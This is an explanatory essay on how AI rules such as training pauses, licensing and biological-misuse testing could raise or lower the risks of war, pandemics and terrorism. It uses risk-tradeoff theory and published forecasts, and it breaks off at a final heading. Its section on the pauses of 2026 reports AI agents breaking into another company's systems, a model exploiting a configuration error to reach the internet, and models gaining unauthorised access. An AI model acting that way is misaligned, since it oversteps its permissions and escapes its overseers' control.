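# How AI regulation affects the risk of war, pandemics and terrorism

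## What is being compared, and why the answer is disputed

Governments and researchers propose many rules to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) itself. Such rules can also change the chance of other disasters, such as a war between great powers, a pandemic or a terrorist attack. People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about how large these side effects are, and sometimes about whether the rules make such disasters more or less likely.

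A one-year pause on the largest AI training runs is a convenient example. A training run fits a model's internal parameters to data, and the largest runs produce the most capable models of their time, called frontier models. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes one possible pause, in which the United States and China both suspend large runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors who check that the biggest AI centres are idle. The aim would be to gain time for safety work. That time might matter a great deal because, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), nobody can foresee all the safety problems or say how hard they will be, and developers who move fast will solve only the easiest ones.

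The same pause would also affect the other three dangers. If both powers observed it, each government might worry less that the other was about to pull ahead. If only one observed it, or if each suspected the other of running a secret programme, the pause could start a confrontation. A pause would also delay later models that could help scientists stop an outbreak but could also help someone start one. A pause on new training would not stop terrorists from using open-weight models that have already been released, which anyone can download, run and modify.

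### The basic terms

AI's own risk is the probability that AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe. It excludes people who use AI to do harm, so a terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen counts under terrorism. Many authors divide the risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them into malicious use, AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Of these, only rogue AIs and accidents that end in a loss of control count as AI's own risk here. Malicious use counts under pandemics and terrorism, and the military side of the race counts under war. Without this separation, an analyst could credit a rule twice for preventing the same attack.

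An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues give a permanent dystopia as an example of such a collapse. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending its prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. If a rule lowered the chance of extinction but raised the chance of such a pandemic, whether it was good on balance would depend on how much worse one thinks extinction is.

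State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of nuclear war does. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk when he introduced the distinction, arises once, during a change such as the arrival of the first superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this distinction to delaying superintelligence. An extra year gives researchers time to make the transition safer, but it also adds a year of exposure to other risks, including those from new technologies that may arrive in the meantime. Delay therefore lowers total risk only if a year of safety research reduces transition risk by more than the other risks add in that year.

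*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a formal model in which a pause stops the transition hazard while the state hazard continues. In the worst case, research achieves nothing during the pause, which then adds exposure equal to its length multiplied by the monthly state hazard and brings no benefit. In the model, successful research also shrinks the state hazard during the pause. But research on controlling AI does little to make nuclear war less likely, so for a danger of that kind the full length of the pause would add exposure.

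### Risk versus risk

The general problem is much older than AI. The standard treatment is John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), which covers topics as different as oestrogen therapy, elderly drivers, pesticides and lead recycling. In its closing chapter, *Resolving Risk Tradeoffs*, Wiener and Graham discuss how to settle such conflicts in general. They call the risk that a measure is meant to reduce the target risk. Any other risk that the measure raises is a countervailing risk, and a reduction in any other risk is an ancillary benefit. For a pause on training runs, the target is the risk from AI itself. A war that the pause provoked would be a countervailing risk, and a war that it prevented would be an ancillary benefit.

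Airbags show how the analysis works. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites American regulators' figures from 1997. Since airbags were introduced in the 1980s, those on the driver's side had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each death. Those on the passenger's side had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five for each death. The combined total of 1,664 saved and 51 killed shows a large net benefit, but not that airbags had moved part of the danger onto children.

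Regulators could have weakened or disconnected the airbags, but then more adults would have died, though fewer children. Wiener describes this as moving along a "risk protection frontier", a curve showing the best combinations of protection against two risks that a society can achieve with its existing means. Better designs can push the whole curve outward, a change he calls "risk-superior". *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) gives the solution to the airbag problem as an example, which was to put children in the rear seat and build airbags that adjust to the occupant.

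An analyst using this method identifies all the important consequences of each option, compares them, and then looks for an option that lowers several risks together. Besides probability and severity, Graham and Wiener consider who bears the harm, when it occurs and how uncertain the estimate is. Wiener accepts that a measure may have side effects, but wants the largest possible difference between the risk it removes and the risk it adds.

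Some of Wiener's cautions apply directly to AI. Only the change that a rule makes should count. Workers who clean up a toxic site face danger, for instance, but they would have faced some danger in another job too, so the rule is responsible only for the difference. Wiener also separates countervailing risks from the harm that people suffer because a rule makes them poorer, which works through a different mechanism. And he insists that side effects are no argument against regulation in general. He thought that three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly helped more than it hurt, but conceded that this is difficult to test because nobody can easily model history without those rules.

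Regulators could count the children killed by airbags and change the design. Wiener points out that nobody can learn in this way from a catastrophe that ends civilisation, which strengthens the case for taking precautions in advance. He adds that those precautions may reduce the risk of one catastrophe while raising the risk of another. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* lists several examples. Nuclear power can slow climate change but raise the risk of nuclear war, and advanced AI could reduce a variety of risks while creating new ones. A rule that holds AI back will tend to prevent some of the new risks, but also to forgo some of the reductions in existing risks.

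### The case that rules make other disasters more likely

Bostrom observes that the world without superintelligence is not safe. He compares building it to risky heart surgery. The longer a patient puts off the operation in the hope of a better surgeon, the greater the chance of a fatal heart attack in the meantime. He thinks an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, could help states avoid war and help counter new bioweapons, so a pause would delay that help. He also expects dangers from sources other than AI to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

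Slower growth might increase these risks in two ways. First, a pause might cause a recession, which could lead people to see the world as a fight over a fixed stock of resources and so increase conflict. Second, humanity may now be rich enough to build doomsday technologies but still too poor to spend heavily on protection against them. If so, slower growth would prolong this dangerous period. Bostrom attributes this longer-run argument to a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

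Regulation could also shift AI development to rival countries. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which the United States shuts down its AI laboratories in a panic. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues in China. Within one to four years AI development has recovered, but the countries least concerned with safety now lead it, and the United States has lost influence. Bostrom adds that a pause might exempt national security, which would move development from companies into the military.

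Neither work measures how often these mechanisms would operate. The stories' teller says that they illustrate patterns and are not predictions. Bostrom's best-known number comes from assuming that people now alive have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, and this holds for any x below about 97%. Nearly all of that margin comes from a cure for ageing. The number is less relevant here than it seems, because the calculation counts only the interests of existing people and does not estimate whether a pause makes war or a pandemic more likely. Bostrom also does not oppose every pause, and thinks that a short one could do the most good late, once very capable systems exist and researchers can test them.

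### The case that rules lower several risks together

The opposing view is that several of the dangers share one cause, so a rule that acts on that cause helps with all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify the cause as the race to build advanced AI first. A developer who neglects safety can move faster than one who does not. Governments that believe the winner will dominate the world will tolerate dangers they would otherwise refuse and keep their work secret, which makes it harder to cooperate on safety. The race therefore raises the risk from AI itself. It also makes war more likely, because it pushes armed forces to automate decisions, leaves each side unsure how strong the other is and, above all, feeds the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. That fear has led states into preventive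 war before.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that when many people have a powerful tool, it takes only one of them to misuse it and cause a disaster. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already had the skill and access to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could multiply that number. If they are right, a rule that restricts access to the most dangerous models, or makes developers pay for the damage their systems cause, would reduce the risk of pandemics and terrorism in addition to any effect on the risk from AI itself.

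Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of a race. In a 2024 essay, he argued that the United States should develop AI quickly, build a lead, and then use part of that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. Judging by China's public conduct, they also doubt that it is racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, the United States would lose less through restraint than opponents of restraint suppose.

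Their argument has weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, and nuclear-armed states have strong reasons not to attack each other's data centres. Advanced AI might also promote peace, for example by helping to monitor arms control agreements. In the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would weaken any restriction.

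The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. The most pessimistic scenarios about rivals involve a pause that one country adopts alone, or one that exempts its military. The gains that Rendall and colleagues hope for depend largely on both powers slowing down. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, mainly whether the AI that a rule delays would have done more to protect people or to arm them. The answer may well differ between war, pandemics and terrorism.

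### The kinds of rule

Five kinds of rule come up again and again, and a single law can combine them.

- Safeguard and testing duties oblige developers to check a model for dangerous abilities and to protect it against misuse.
- Licensing forbids developers to train or release certain models without a permit, and Bostrom warns that regulators would struggle to define the conditions precisely enough.
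- Moratoria stop a whole class of work, such as training runs above a certain size, either for a fixed period or until further notice.
- Export controls keep advanced chips and the means of making them from foreign buyers; they can slow AI even where governments adopt them for other reasons, though Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own.
- International agreements commit several states to the same limits, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a severe one, which would restrict both computing power and research on algorithms, possibly for decades, while conceding that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

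An assessment of any of these rules has to begin with the rule's exact terms and what would happen if nobody adopted it, because each side effect is a difference between what happens with the rule and what happens without it. The next step is to put the size of each risk on a single scale, so that a small change in a large risk can be compared with a large change in a small one. Delay and slower growth follow, because both affect all the other dangers at once. War then needs two separate examinations, one of how the rule could prevent it and one of how the rule could provoke it. Pandemics and terrorism come next, and the last step is to add up the effects.

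## Describe the rule and what would happen without it

"A pause" can mean a treaty with inspectors or a ban on companies in one country. A description of a rule therefore has to cover whom it binds, what it forbids, how long it lasts, how governments enforce it, who is exempt, and what everyone outside it does in the meantime. The last point is easy to forget because it isn't written in any law. For example, a US law that fines American companies doesn't determine whether a Chinese company speeds up.

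The counterfactual, or what would happen without the rule, includes the changes companies would make anyway, such as releasing some models, delaying others and rewriting their own policies.

### Three example rules

The comparison uses three hypothetical rules. Rule A requires testing frontier models for biological misuse, such as help with making a pathogen, and blocking that misuse before release. Rule B is a verified one-year pause by the United States and China on the largest training runs. Rule C is a one-year pause on the same runs by the United States alone. The details in the table are assumptions.

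| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers that release frontier models in a country with the rule | All developers in the United States and China, including military ones | All developers in the United States, including military ones |
| What it forbids | Release before the developer has tested for biological misuse and blocked it | Training runs above an agreed size | Training runs above the same size |
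| How long it lasts | Indefinitely, at a cost of about one month per release | One year | One year |
| Enforcement | A regulator reviews the tests and can block a release | Inspectors visit the largest data centres in both countries | American officials inspect American data centres |
| Exemptions | Smaller models and models already on the market | Smaller runs and the use of existing models | Smaller runs and the use of existing models |
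| What the unbound do | Developers elsewhere go on releasing models | Developers in third countries go on training | Developers in China and elsewhere go on training |
| Without the rule | Companies test as their own policies require | Development continues, with occasional company pauses | Development continues, with occasional company pauses |

Small changes to these terms can matter a great deal. Rules B and C let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden training on the same chips. This is harder than confirming that the machines are idle, which is all inspectors would have to do if the rules stopped all use of the largest data centres. A military exemption would change Rule C even more, because development could then continue in secret as military work.

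How much Rule A delays a developer depends on whether the monthly delays add up. Suppose a developer releases four models in a row. If it trains each model while testing the previous one, every model arrives one month late. If it needs each finished model to build the next, the fourth model arrives four months late. Developers increasingly use their models this way. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Rule A restricts release but not internal use, so its delays should mostly overlap with other work.

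What the tests cover also matters, because a rule can use up safety researchers' time as well as the developer's. In one story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an outdated law obliges a company's safety team to spend months on a model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos. One member wants to examine capabilities that worry her far more, and her manager threatens to fire her if she works on anything else. The story is invented, but the problem is real, and measuring only how long the tests delay the developer would miss it.

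### Bostrom's three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who brings them about. One developer might be ahead of its competitors as it nears artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. It could then use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, because he puts current leads at a few months. He thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead.

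A government moratorium can last longer, so it may last too long. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt a moratorium as a practical measure are more likely to lift it on time than politicians who adopt it because of a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence. He also expects a moratorium to increase the risks of bureaucracy, a shift towards military work, and a "self-coup", in which leaders already in office seize total power.

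An international prohibition with good verification might avoid some of that, because it would leave less room for military exemptions. But if enforcement were tight, development would stop everywhere, so the prohibition could more easily become permanent, and the body enforcing it might become oppressive. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in the least cooperative states and in the secret programmes of states that had signed. Bostrom thinks narrower agreements, on safety standards or short pauses, might reduce some of these risks.

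Rule B is a narrow agreement of this sort, and Rule C is a government moratorium. Rule A is closest to regulation that allows release once a model meets a safety standard, and is not a pause.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Many of these share a mechanism. He doesn't assign them probabilities, so the list is more useful for checking a rule's terms than for estimating its effects.

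In three of them, work moves instead of stopping. It goes to other developers and countries, into the military, or into the secret programmes of states that cheat on an agreement. Rule C is the most likely to push work abroad, while the main worry with Rule B is cheating.

Three others concern bad design and rules that outlive their purpose. Companies may fill in forms while the real dangers go untouched, enforcement may push society towards totalitarian rule, and a brief moratorium may turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom explains that the last could happen even if nobody intended it, because governments might postpone the end of a pause each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries more about a single international body with wide discretion.

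Size limits can also favour the largest companies. Another story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a law that requires a licence to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. In that story, useful open-weight models disappear, everyone has to buy from a few big companies, and those companies' profits double. In a third story, regulators refuse computing power for a harmless safety experiment but approve requests from military contractors, whose paperwork fits the forms. Rule A could also slightly favour large developers, because a month of testing burdens small developers more.

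Two of Bostrom's entries, the recession and the longer exposure to other dangers, come from waiting itself.

Five more entries are political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again later. Warnings that people ignore may discredit those who gave them if no catastrophe follows. Talk of a pause may persuade governments that AI is a strategic prize, turn some campaigners violent, or lead companies to unite against safety researchers. All of these except the early pause could happen even if no rule passed. Someone deciding whether to start a campaign therefore has to count these harms, but a legislator voting on a finished bill can ignore the damage the campaign has already done. Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign can also do good, for example if governments fund more safety research as a compromise.

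### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

The remaining entry is the build-up of computing power, often called an "overhang". A pause stops developers from using chips for large training runs, but manufacturers can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can jump straight to a far more capable model. Bostrom considers such a leap riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary hardware is enough to train such a model.

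Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. Without a pause, developers would use that growth gradually, over several models. After a one-year pause, the first run could be twice as large as the last one before it. On these assumptions, the larger run would make up part of the delay but would not bring powerful AI forward, because the same chips would have existed without the pause. The world would lose the intermediate models and whatever people would have learned from using and testing them. Whether the pause is worthwhile then depends on whether people would learn more from a year of safety research than from those models.

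One reply to the argument is that governments can watch the chips as well as the training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that chips suit this purpose because advanced training needs a great many of them, large collections are detectable and easy to count, and the supply chain is concentrated. A government that knew where the chips were could end a pause gradually by raising the permitted size of a training run in small steps.

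The reply weakens as the pause gets longer. Barnett and Scher concede that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, so inspectors might have to watch more and more chips. Some chips may be in sensitive military facilities, and countries may eventually build their own chip industries. These problems are probably manageable over a single year but would be severe over decades, which is why proposals for a long halt tend to restrict research on algorithms too.

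The build-up hardly matters under Rule A. Under Rule B, it happens in both countries at once, and they could agree to restart gradually. Under Rule C, chips accumulate in the United States while Chinese developers keep using theirs, so American companies would have the means and a strong reason to make the sudden leap that Bostrom fears.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost in time

Until recently, any estimate of what developers lose by pausing was guesswork. In 2026, two leading American developers paused parts of their own work, and both published accounts of it.

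OpenAI first interrupted training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the restricted systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. That pause lasted 11 days,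 according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic interrupted different parts of the process. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, for about a month in April, the company froze changes to the practice tasks it uses to train its models. During the freeze, staff found faults in more than 10% of those tasks. In August, the company disclosed that it had paused the higher-risk tasks for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* points out that neither company stopped completely, and that campaigners for a pause want a much broader and longer one.

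The longest delay came at the end of the year, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In the announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. However, smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

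These cases give only rough guidance on the three rules. None of the pauses was for biological testing, so they cannot confirm that Rule A would cause a one-month delay, though they show that developers will accept delays of about that length. The pauses under Rules B and C would last a year, almost nine times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. Nobody has tried a pause that long, and its effects may differ from those of a pause of a few weeks. A company that expects to resume in January can keep its researchers and move them to security work, but over a year some of them might leave for a country without the rule.

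The cases also show that it is hard to predict what companies would do without a law, even from their own commitments. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but still delayed a model nine months later.

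### What existing laws require

Existing laws resemble Rule A more than Rules B or C. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It sets no fixed waiting period before release, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law caps the size of training runs. The delay they cause therefore depends on how much extra testing companies do because of them, and no published figure isolates that amount.

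Amodei wants federal law to go further. Under his proposals, as UA.News summarises them, companies would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models for biological and other dangers, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. If Congress passed such a law, Rule A would add very little to it, so the rule's effect would be much smaller than without that law.

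### What governments might do instead

Governments may also respond to AI in ways unrelated to the proposed rule. Barnett and Scher describe four possible futures. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private companies remain in charge, roughly as they are now. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rate each future on four risks, including "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

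| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgement and follow mainly from how the scenarios are described. They represent the views of one team, not of MIRI as a whole, and come with no probabilities. Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt, which has the best ratings. That row describes a halt that works, although they list difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks. A failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other scenarios.

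Even so, the table shows that the effect of a halt depends heavily on what would happen without it. Compared with Light-Touch, a halt lowers the risk of misuse from high to low. Compared with a US National Project, it leaves the risk of misuse low but lowers the risk of war from high to low. Two people who agree entirely about the halt itself may therefore disagree about whether it would reduce terrorism a lot or not at all, because they expect different things to happen without it.

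### How a wrong counterfactual reverses a verdict

An example with invented numbers shows how the verdict on Rule A depends on what developers would do without it. Suppose an unprotected model would add 10 units of risk from biological attacks, a model that complies with Rule A would add 2, and the rule would delay useful medical research by a month, which does 1 unit of harm. If developers would otherwise release their models unprotected, the rule removes 8 units of risk and is clearly worthwhile. If they would have protected their models almost as well anyway, leaving 2.5 units, the rule removes only half a unit and does slightly more harm than good. Voluntary protection can weaken under commercial pressure, so the rule should be compared with what companies would do without it over its whole life, not just in the month it passes.

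Rule C's crucial assumption is about China. Barnett and Scher argue that a pause by the United States alone may be enough for a short time if its lead is large, but that China has to join if the lead is small. They add that stopping first would show sincerity, because it requires a sacrifice, and might make an agreement easier to reach. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of those companies, so he is well informed but not an independent source.

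If American companies start with a nine-month lead and Chinese developers continue at their usual pace, which matches the American one, the Chinese developers spend the first nine months of Rule C catching up. The most capable models in the world do not improve during that time. Chinese developers then move ahead for the last three months, so American companies are three months behind when they resume. The moratorium has delayed the world's most advanced AI by nine months instead of twelve. With an initial lead of six months, the delay is six months and China ends up six months ahead. The world gets the full twelve months of delay without the United States falling behind only if the lead is at least a year.

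An analyst who assumed that everyone would stop would have credited Rule C with the full year and no loss of position, but those are the effects of Rule B. The calculation could also be too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, since they would slow down once there was nothing new to copy, or if American companies recovered quickly by using the chips that had accumulated. It could be too optimistic if the Chinese government saw the moratorium as an opportunity and spent more.

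## Estimate the risks on one scale

Suppose a rule lowers the risk from AI itself by one percentage point and raises the chance of a great-power war by one point. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the two percentages measure. The first might be the chance of extinction this century, and the second might be the chance that a war kills 10 million people by 2045. To compare them, an analyst has to choose one kind of outcome and one period, then convert both estimates to match.

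Published estimates rarely use the same units. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI insiders often quote a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The article adds that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. Estimates for war and pandemics draw on more history, but are also mostly judgements.

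### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely each major danger was to cause an existential catastrophe within about 100 years. His figures are a useful historical reference because they put very different dangers on the same scale. The last column shows them as yearly averages.

| Danger | Chance over a century | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
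| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

Ord told readers not to treat his estimates as precise or completely objective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". The gap between AI and engineered pandemics is only a factor of three, which is too small to rely on by that standard. The gap between AI and nuclear war is a factor of 100, so a fairly large error in either figure might not close it.

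Some critics think the errors are larger still. One of them, Fodor, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, according to a summary of forecasts by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. That is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the size of the numbers matters even to readers who would like less risk in any case, because much lower figures would undermine Ord's main thesis that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk.

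McAleese points out that Ord's 10% figure for AI already assumes a significant effort to make AI safe, and guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a risk of about 50%. An analyst who subtracts the benefit of a new safety rule from Ord's figure may therefore count some of the same effort twice.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much. On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the collapse in funding for work on arms control, and the last major nuclear treaty between Russia and the United States, which was due to expire in 2026. On pandemics, he weighed the rapid development of Covid vaccines against continuing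 research that makes pathogens more dangerous. On AI, he thought that competition between companies had increased the risk and that government attention had reduced it.

Informed judgements can also go out of date quickly. Ord wrote in the book that a great-power war in the 2020s seemed almost unthinkable. In the talk four years later, he said the situation was much worse than anyone had expected when he was writing.

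### Convert a century's risk to a yearly one

If the yearly risk is r and stays the same, the chance of getting through 100 years safely is (1 − r)^100. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the risk over the century. Solving for r gives:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

For engineered pandemics, P is 1/30, so r = 1 − (29/30)^(1/100), or about 0.034% a year. Dividing P by 100 gives 0.033%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for large risks. A 90% risk over a century corresponds to about 2.3% a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.9%.

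The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year. This is a reasonable simplification for a state risk such as nuclear war, but less so for engineered pandemics. The tools for making pathogens are spreading, so a constant annual estimate may overstate the risk now and understate it later.

The yearly average is misleading for AI because most of Ord's 10% comes from the transition to advanced AI. A one-year pause might remove much more than 0.105 percentage points of that risk, or none of it, depending on how safety research went. The yearly figure is useful for the background hazard, but AI's own risk should stay a single probability for the whole transition.

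### The forecasting tournament

Ord's estimates are one person's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect many opinions under common rules in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away.

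The participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Nobody in 2022 could reward a correct forecast about 2100, so the organisers also asked people to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who did it best.

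The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those fields.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The tournament's funders worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about them in separate surveys. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and natural ones 1%. They put the chances of extinction at 0.01% and 0.0018% respectively. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts gave a similar estimate for natural catastrophes, 0.85%. But only 14 of these experts answered the first survey,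 and seven the second.

These figures are all far below Ord's, except the one for nuclear war. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, close to his 0.1%, but their figure for engineered pathogens is about 300 times lower than his. Part of the gap arises because Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, but that difference is unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

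### Why the experts and superforecasters disagreed

The tournament was supposed to bring the experts and superforecasters closer together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed little, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' extinction estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons, so the ratios are almost the same.

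One possible explanation is that the experts were unusual people. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were more open to unorthodox ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so their answers may depend as much on a general sense of how dangerous the world is as on knowledge of any one danger.

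The superforecasters' low figures for AI partly reflect doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are a better starting point for someone who expects such AI before 2070.

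Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. For extinction from AI by 2100, the top fifth of the AI experts gave 0.24% instead of 3%, but that was only five people. Hadshar also warns that the superforecasters did better on this measure because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

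The wording of a question can matter even more. A separate survey of the public asked some people for a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in a million. Those who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk that were lower by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees said that the size of the effect surprised the team and that they expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that.

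### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

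The results do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. Participants who did well on these questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so we cannot use this check to decide whose long-term estimates deserve more trust.

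A better check will take years, because the next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. For now, it is safer to run the assessment separately with each group's figures than to average them. If a rule looks good on one set and bad on the other, an average would hide that the result depends on which group's figures are used.

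### The nuclear forecasts

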